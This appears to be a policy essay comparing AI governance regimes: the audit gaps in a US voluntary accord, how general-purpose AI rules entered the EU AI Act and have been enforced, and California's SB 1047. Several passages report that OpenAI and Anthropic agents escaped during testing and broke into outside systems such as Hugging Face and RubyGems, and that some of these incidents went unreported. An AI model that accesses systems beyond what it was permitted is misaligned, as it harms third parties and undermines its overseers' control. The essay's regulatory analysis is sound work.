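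The Accord is weakest on public checking. An outside auditor is a real advance on 2023, when the companies promised only to involve outside experts in red-teaming. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and receive a favourable report. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules, but the four layers do leave these terms undefined. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the Accord sets no deadline for the audits. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditors' findings.

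Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the board set a standard for auditors' independence and published their main findings, outsiders could judge the companies on more than what the companies choose to disclose.

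## How general-purpose AI rules entered the EU AI Act

When the White House announced its voluntary commitments in July 2023, the EU had been working on a law for more than two years. The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI by risk. It would have banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, required transparency about some others and added no requirements for the rest. For example, software that screens job applicants could face strict requirements, while a spam filter would not (Uuk 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

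A system's risk category depended on its intended purpose, but a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 had no single purpose. It could screen applicants, summarise medical notes or write advertisements. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating such systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

The proposal also burdened anyone who built on someone else's model. As Mozilla (2022) explained, a company that adapted a general-purpose model to a specific purpose, or trained it further on its own data, would take over all the provider's responsibilities. A small firm that turned GPT-3 into a hiring tool might have had to answer for training data it had never seen. If a thousand firms did this, each would have to deal separately with the same flaws, while OpenAI, which could fix them at the source, would owe very little. In *Statement on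 the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) based his case for regulating models on this point, arguing that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

### Did ChatGPT surprise the lawmakers?

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. Uuk replies that people had spotted the gap in the law long before, and that legislators adapted the text as the technology changed. He is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, so he has an interest in showing that they were well considered. The official drafts support his dates, but some of his descriptions are generous.

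The Commission's public consultation closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 responses, according to JD Supra. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August, the Future of Life Institute predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3" and wanted the law to require a risk assessment of all their intended uses and foreseeable misuses.

Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge, gave a similar warning in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), more than fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They pointed out that the proposal didn't make clear whether the original developer or the company that adapted its model had to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to deal with general-purpose systems before these systems became more dominant in the market. They also suggested that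 the EU's public database of AI systems might one day need to record the computing power behind each one.

These submissions show that the problem was public knowledge, but they don't show that many people worried about it. The first official response was to propose an exemption for general-purpose AI. It came in November 2021 from Slovenia, which then held the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Under the Slovenian draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), selling or using a general-purpose system would "not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Only a company that gave the system a regulated purpose would have duties. Uuk credits the Slovenians with the idea that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but was more critical at the time. In *The EU AI law will not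 be future-proof*, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) complained that the draft still failed to address the harms from these systems.

The French presidency's draft of 13 May 2022 (Council of the EU, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*, 2022) deleted the exemption and imposed duties on providers of any general-purpose system that others might use for a high-risk purpose. Providers would have to manage the risks, check their training data, write technical documentation and make the system accurate and secure. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt. A larger company could avoid these duties by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

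By then, several committees of the European Parliament had suggested their own amendments, as the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) records. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and too soon for the chatbot to have had much influence. The governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. But according to *Byte by byte*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's study of lobbying on the Act, they left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later.

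ChatGPT had a much clearer effect on the Parliament. In March 2023 its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating AI that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this would cover many activities that weren't risky at all. In June the Parliament settled on separate rules for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers of these models would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Those whose models generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

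The Future of Life Institute and some of its harshest critics both wanted the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru and Sarah Myers West, who had objected to the institute's pause letter, helped lead a group of experts who wanted regulation to cover the technology's whole life cycle, according to a Mozilla Foundation announcement. At least in Brussels, worries about runaway AI and about present harms both led people to support duties for developers.

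The idea of giving duties to developers of general-purpose AI predated ChatGPT. The Parliament's approach was new in applying duties to the model itself, even if nobody used it for anything high-risk. The final structure came later. Before a round of talks in October 2023, the Council of the EU had only "potential landing zones" for a deal on general-purpose AI, with no drafted text. Officials wrote down the compute threshold in November and changed it by a factor of ten about a week later.

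Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have covered general-purpose AI, but in a form closer to the French draft. Many companies might then have avoided its duties by adding a few sentences to their instructions.

### The fight over self-regulation

The Council, Parliament and Commission negotiate the final text of EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues. At one of these in November 2023, the Parliament's team walked out because France and Germany no longer wanted the law to regulate foundation models. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room, he would have put the Act's chances at 0% or 10%.

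Italy joined France and Germany, and the three governments then circulated an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate only the uses of AI, because the risks lie there and not in the technology. They also opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and wanted European companies to be able to compete. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that regulating applications instead of the technology was necessary "to play in the top AI league worldwide", as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported.

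The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Every developer would have to publish a model card describing what the model can do and where it fails, with details such as its size and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A new public body could check the cards and would publicise suspected violations. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could create them if developers repeatedly broke the codes during an observation period and didn't correct the problem. The governments also rejected a second tier of stricter duties for the most powerful models.

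National industry explains some of this. Meyer (2023) noted in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, a German developer backed by SAP and Bosch. France had Mistral, which raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding and had about eighteen employees. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who led its lobbying, had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022. In the summer of 2023, he helped organise an open letter from about 150 European companies. O told Reuters, in a report carried by the Lincoln Daily News, that the companies objected mainly to the Parliament's move from a risk-based approach to a technology-based one.

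Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to the programming language C in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He argued that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and not the language. The comparison is weak because C doesn't help a beginner work out how to attack a hospital's computers, while a capable enough model might. Still, it was reasonable in 2023 to doubt that many models were that capable.

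The argument also suited American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft had told the Commission in March to focus on the risk of the applications "and not on the technology", and that OpenAI had said the same before it released ChatGPT. *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), by the European AI ethics forum AI4People, accused the three governments of representing non-European interests. It pointed out that the European Digital SME Alliance, which has 45,000 business members, wanted foundation models regulated. Smaller firms had good reason to want this, because most would be building on other companies' models.

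Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quotes an anonymous Parliament official who called the three countries' paper "a declaration of war". Voss also rejected it, although he had opposed the stricter proposal in March. According to Meyer, he argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which was exactly what the Parliament was asking for. In a letter to the three countries' leaders, published by EISMD (2023), an institute for science, media and democracy, critics warned that separate codes would produce a confusing patchwork, making supervision harder and compliance more expensive.

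Voss was right that the two sides were closer than the language suggested. The model cards would have contained much of the information the final Act requires for ordinary models. The serious disagreements were over penalties and over extra duties for the strongest models. The White House's voluntary commitments were only four months old, so nobody had much evidence yet on how well AI companies behave without penalties.

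### The compromise

The negotiators reached a deal in December after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours. The Parliament got binding duties and a second tier, while the governments that wanted a lighter touch got short lists of duties for most models and fewer still for open ones. To qualify as open, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, under a licence that lets others use, change and share it. Uuk's summary of the final duties comes to this:

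| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and red-team the model | No | No | Yes |
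| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |

Systemic risk means large-scale harm that could come from the abilities of the most advanced models. The negotiators' draft of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lists many examples, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, loss of human control, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy.

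The Act uses a compute threshold as a first test for systemic risk. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

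The compute threshold was one of the last things to change. In the draft of 28 November, attached to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), it was 10^26, the figure in Biden's executive order and later in California's SB 1047. Under that draft, a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU was also presumed to have a significant effect on the European market. By 6 December the threshold was 10^25 and the business-user test had been removed. These changes brought more models under the stricter rules of the top tier, but the officials also limited the duty to evaluate models, which had covered all general-purpose models, to that tier, weakening the rules for the rest.

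### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or part of one) in the training data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. That comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 operations, which is about 3% of the threshold.

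OpenAI hasn't published training compute figures for its later models, so people have had to estimate them. Hacker put GPT-4 above 10^25 floating-point operations and GPT-3.5 at around 10^24. If both had been new models under the Act, OpenAI would have had to test GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents involving it and protect it from cyberattacks. For GPT-3.5, it would have had to provide only the documents and the copyright policy.

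The first version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the model that alarmed Brussels would have landed in the lower tier unless the Commission had moved it up. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the threshold is supposed to pick out models with unusual abilities, while politicians were alarmed partly by how many people were suddenly using ChatGPT. A law that also counted users might have treated the two models more alike.

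The November draft set the compute threshold at 10^26, which probably no model then on the market would have reached. Hacker thought that even a threshold of 10^25 was reached only by GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others.

### Rushed, vague or too weak?

The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, but complaints about the deal continued. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded by large technology companies, had told Fortune (2023) that lawmakers "should have hit pause" until they better understood what they were regulating.

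This criticism is unfair to the Act as a whole, because officials had spent more than two years discussing whether general-purpose developers should have duties. It applies better to the two tiers, which negotiators had worked on for about two months, and especially to the threshold. But missing the deadline could have meant a long delay because, as Meyer pointed out, elections in June 2024 would bring a new Parliament and a new Commission. Rushing the threshold was also safer than rushing the law's basic structure, since the Commission could change the number later.

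Mensch still thought the law premature, but in March 2025 he told Bertuzzi (2025) that it was "in a workable state" and that Europe had bigger problems, such as its fragmented market. This complaint was much milder than O's warning in 2023 that the Parliament's version would in effect prohibit European language models. The final rules were lighter than that version, so O may have been right about the text he was criticising, but Mistral evidently came to accept the compromise.

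The text is also vague. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, a model could lose that status when a competitor releases something better, without becoming any less dangerous. Gstrein and colleagues found the definition of general-purpose AI rather unspecific as well, but suggested that legislators may have chosen it for its flexibility. They questioned how enforceable and democratically legitimate the new rules would be.

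Uuk defends leaving the details out of the law because the Code of Practice can change as the technology does. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute. But the letter EISMD published had warned that filling gaps after a law has passed limits parliamentary debate. Its warning about self-regulation also applies to the Code, because the people writing the Code would settle questions that members of Parliament never voted on.

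Others thought the Act was too weak. Hacker called the duties for ordinary models "extremely toothless" and wanted cybersecurity, red-teaming and measures against illegal content for every foundation model. He proposed lowering the threshold to 10^24, which would have included GPT-3.5. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) also criticises the high threshold, as well as the exceptions for open models and the exclusion of purely military systems.

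Hacker answered the worry about cost with a study by The Future Society, which estimated compliance at roughly 1% of development costs for models of about 10^24 operations. The Future Society wanted strict rules, so its estimate may be low, but even several times that figure would probably not have ruined a company that could afford to train such a model. The better argument against a lower threshold was that few people could name a serious danger posed by GPT-3.5 but not by an ordinary search engine. Hacker also wanted to ban developers from releasing the weights of high-performing models at around 10^23 operations. The negotiators were probably right to refuse, since Meta had already released a model that large and a ban couldn't have recalled the copies.

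## How the EU's general-purpose AI rules have worked since 2025

The deal of December 2023 requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act doesn't specify how to run the tests or how many days developers have to report. The negotiators left such details to the Code of Practice, so companies had to wait for the Code to learn what compliance would involve.

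### The Code of Practice

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. One was Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the pause letter. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants contributed. The Act's deadline for the Code was 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) notes that this was three weeks before the duties began.

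The European Parliament had no vote on the details, but so many people were involved that it's hard to argue a few officials settled them in private.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the few that make the most advanced models. The transparency chapter is mostly a form on which a provider records how it built the model and what the model is for. In the copyright chapter, providers promise that their web crawlers will follow websites' machine-readable instructions to stay out, and that copyright holders will have a way to complain.

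The safety chapter is the most demanding. A company writes a safety framework and tests each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It normally brings in outside evaluators and sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Much of this resembles what companies promised at Seoul. They still choose their own limits for acceptable risk, but now they have to justify those limits to a regulator.

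Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that a company can show it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to prove that it meets them.

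### Who signed

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies France and Germany had tried to protect in 2023. In early July, Mistral's chief executive had joined more than 40 other European business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, but the company agreed to sign the Code later that month.

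Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He was right that some measures went further. The Act requires developers to test their most capable models but lets them use their own staff, while signatories to the Code normally have to involve outsiders. But this is a better argument for complying with the Act in some other way, which Meta was free to do, than for his claim in the same post that Europe was on the wrong path.

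Musk's xAI, which had stayed out of the White House commitments, signed the most demanding of the Code's three chapters, on safety, but turned down the other two. The company said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright chapter an overreach and other parts of the Act and the Code deeply harmful to innovation. Google signed all three chapters but warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development of AI.

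Bertuzzi reported that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. That is hard to believe because Meta refused, although the Commission certainly meant its promise of lighter scrutiny to persuade companies to sign.

### A year without fines

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply. Most companies will have replaced their older frontier models by then, so the extra time matters mainly for models whose weights people have downloaded and still use.

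For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules. The AI Office spent that time helping providers comply, especially those that had signed the Code, as EUbusiness explained. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the office's approach very cooperative.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), access and evaluate models (Article 92), order a company to fix problems (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

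### What the AI Office has done with its powers

There is little public record of how the rules have worked. By early December 2026, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information and was questioning at least two companies about incidents, but no fine, corrective order or recall had become public.

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. They also had to describe what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can then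 be fined.

In September the Commission's language became harsher. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers it was "high time" to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

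The next month, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests. This was a modest use of the law, but under the White House commitments an official who got an unsatisfactory answer could only ask again.

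The AI Office is also small. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission wanted 38 more staff, but that depended on the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

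Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the staff to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was describing criticism of the pace and resources of the Commission's enforcement.

The Commission may also have political reasons for caution. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Still, four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that will survive in court. If the AI Office has done nothing more by the end of 2027, the critics' complaint will be much stronger.

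### Models that escape during testing

The investigations raise a legal question that the negotiators of 2023 didn't settle, which is whether the Act covers incidents during testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover those incidents.

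The Commission holds that the duties for the most advanced models last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act gives this view some support, because the duty to notify the Commission about a model can arise before its training ends. The Act's exclusion for research also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But lawmakers wrote that exception with planned trials outside a laboratory in mind, and it's unclear whether it covers a test that accidentally became a real attack.

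The Commission's reading seems to suit the law's purpose better, since a model that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous whether or not anyone can buy it yet. But some of the remedies are a poor fit for unreleased models. A recall, for example, does nothing about a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also told Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. Pandit suggested that regulators spell out stronger measures, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problem.

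Incident reporting has a similar gap. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, although Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed that incident in September. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company also failed to report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board.

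OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that is right, OpenAI may not have had to report anything, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that only enters a server and reads some files may cause none of these. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future.

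Making companies report everything wouldn't work either. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti* cites an observatory that counted more than 300 cases of out-of-control AI in July 2026, or about eight for each member of the AI Office's safety team. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets into a system it has no permission to use, even if it does no damage.

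### The Digital Omnibus

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the general-purpose rules, the EU postponed much of the rest of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which entered into force in late July 2026. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models, and Lawfare's analysis of the proposal found no direct effect on the AI Office's powers over those models.

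| Part of the Act | In the 2021 proposal? | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses | Yes | February 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban from December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | No | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | No | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for older general-purpose models | No | August 2027 | Unchanged |
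| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Yes | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Yes | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Lawmakers added the general-purpose AI rules late, but those rules took effect more than two years before the high-risk rules at the centre of the original plan. A company that makes software for screening job applicants still has no high-risk duties under the Act, even though the company whose model it uses has had duties since 2025.

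The general-purpose rules were a late addition to the AI Act, but negotiators had always planned to start them a year before the high-risk rules, and they were much easier to start. Their earlier start therefore doesn't show that they were better written. A few dozen companies make general-purpose models, and one office in Brussels supervises them. The high-risk rules cover a huge number of businesses and depend on technical standards, which were late, and on regulators in 27 countries. By March 2026, only eight of those countries had reportedly told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

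The early start may have protected the general-purpose rules from delay. In July 2025, business leaders asked to postpone both these rules and the high-risk ones. By the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus, most leading developers had signed the Code and had been under the new duties for three months, so there was less to gain from a delay.

### Has the Act held Europe back?

Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. People who think the EU's rules have held Europe back usually start with this gap, but it opened before any general-purpose duty applied. Anticipation of the law could have deterred companies, but Europe also had less venture capital and a more fragmented market.

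The best-known cost estimate has a similar weakness. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the same industry-funded think tank as Castro, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth. It based this on the Commission's original proposal, which had no duties for general-purpose models. Researchers at CEPS who had worked on the cost study behind the estimate objected that many companies already did some of what the law would require.

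Critics also point to products that companies kept out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was over whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. In April 2025 Meta also excluded companies based in the EU from its licence for Llama 4. These decisions hurt European developers, but they came before the general-purpose duties began and are better evidence about European technology law as a whole than about those duties.

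In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and a prominent critic of Europe's lack of competitiveness, called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. But he said the Act's first rules had arrived without major complications, and that the Code of Practice had helped to clarify who was responsible for what. That same month Mistral raised €1.7 billion, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as the lead investor. This suggests that a European developer could still attract large investments under the rules. One company's success can't show that the rules were harmless, though, since nobody can count the start-ups that people decided not to found.

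### Have companies changed what they do?

The evidence for benefits is also weak. Most leading developers already had safety frameworks because of the Seoul commitments. The best example of a possible effect is xAI, which published its overdue framework in August 2025, the month after it agreed to sign the Code's safety chapter. The Code may have prompted this, but xAI had already promised to publish a framework.

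Outsiders also can't see most of what signatories produce under the Code. Signatories send their model reports to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public would have trouble judging how good the reports are.

The summary of training data is a cleaner test of the rules' effect, because the White House commitments contained nothing like it and few companies would publish one by choice. A year after the requirement took effect, Euractiv found that many developers had provided only sketchy information or none. The obvious explanation is that nobody could fine them. If the summaries improve now that the AI Office has written to the companies, that will be good evidence that penalties matter.

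The report on the Hugging Face break-in is probably the clearest gain so far. OpenAI was legally required to tell a regulator about serious incidents. But it also disclosed the break-in publicly, so the authorities would have known about it without the Act. The Act added the regulator's power to demand more documents and answers to further questions.

### What if the EU had waited for a separate law?

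In December 2023 the negotiators could have dropped the general-purpose rules, passed the rest of the AI Act and left models to a later law. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission that took office in December 2024 had proposed a separate law on its first day, and that law had taken as long, it would have entered into force in March 2028.

A short law can pass faster. The Omnibus took about eight months, so a narrow law on frontier models might have been in force by late 2025. But the Omnibus mostly gave companies more time, which was easy to agree on because governments and industry both wanted it. The AI Liability Directive is a more worrying comparison. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue for damages, then announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate law on general-purpose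 models would have faced the same political mood and opposition from the Trump administration.

If lawmakers had waited, they would have known more about what the models could do. They could have written rules for models from scratch instead of fitting them into a law about products, and might have explicitly covered testing inside a company. But the incidents that exposed the gap in the rules on internal testing happened in the summer of 2026, so a law passed in 2025 might easily have had the same gap. A law passed later would have left the AI Office with no power to question OpenAI about Hugging Face.

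On this record, adding the rules in 2023 looks like the better choice, mainly because the likely alternative was several years with no rules for these models. The benefits so far are small, but so are the drawbacks anyone has traced to this part of the Act. Removing the exclusion for testing would take an amendment, though, and the member states gave the Omnibus final approval on 29 June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

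## California's SB 1047: the bill, the campaign and the veto

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024, a month before the European Parliament approved the AI Act. According to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's*, he wanted to legally require the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other governments. Lawmakers amended the bill ten times before passing it in late August, so people arguing about it that summer often had different versions in mind.

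### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost test would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price then halves, a company can use twice as many operations and still stay outside the law. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but it couldn't have lowered the $100 million floor.

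A company would also have become the developer of a new covered model if it spent more than $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's covered model and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to do so. Fine-tuning means training a model further on extra data.

In 2024 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the models these thresholds would cover as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

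The purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, when a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
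- Other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. For example, it would not have made a developer liable for harm caused by a model repeating information from a chemistry textbook.

Developers would have had duties from before training until well after release:

- Before training, a developer must secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. The protocol describes how the developer will test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown.
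- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer must assess whether it could cause critical harm. It must keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and it can't go ahead if the risk is unreasonable.
- Every year from 2026, the developer must hire an independent auditor and publish the audit report, with secrets removed. A senior executive must also sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general.
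- Within 72 hours of learning about a safety incident, the developer must report it to the attorney general. Incidents include the theft of a model's weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if they demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm.

The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled. A company that published a model's weights would not have needed a way to switch off copies on other people's computers.

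The bill would also have imposed duties on data centres with very large computing clusters, defined by the same size threshold as in Biden's executive order. Their operators would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, ask what the compute was for, and be able to cut the customer off. This resembles the tracking of large pools of computing power that the pause letter had called for.

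The bill would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about violations, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. The protection would also have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on compute would have risked up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could also have awarded damages, which might have been far larger. The bill would not have required developers to have a licence.

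### The August amendments

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the development of powerful models. Many companies disliked it. On 15 August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed the bill with many amendments that Wiener had accepted after talking to the industry. According to Tech Policy Press, the main amendments removed the division and criminal penalties for perjury, and stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties before any harm had occurred. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* explains that the attorney general could still do so if the violation posed an imminent threat. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was also added in this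 round.

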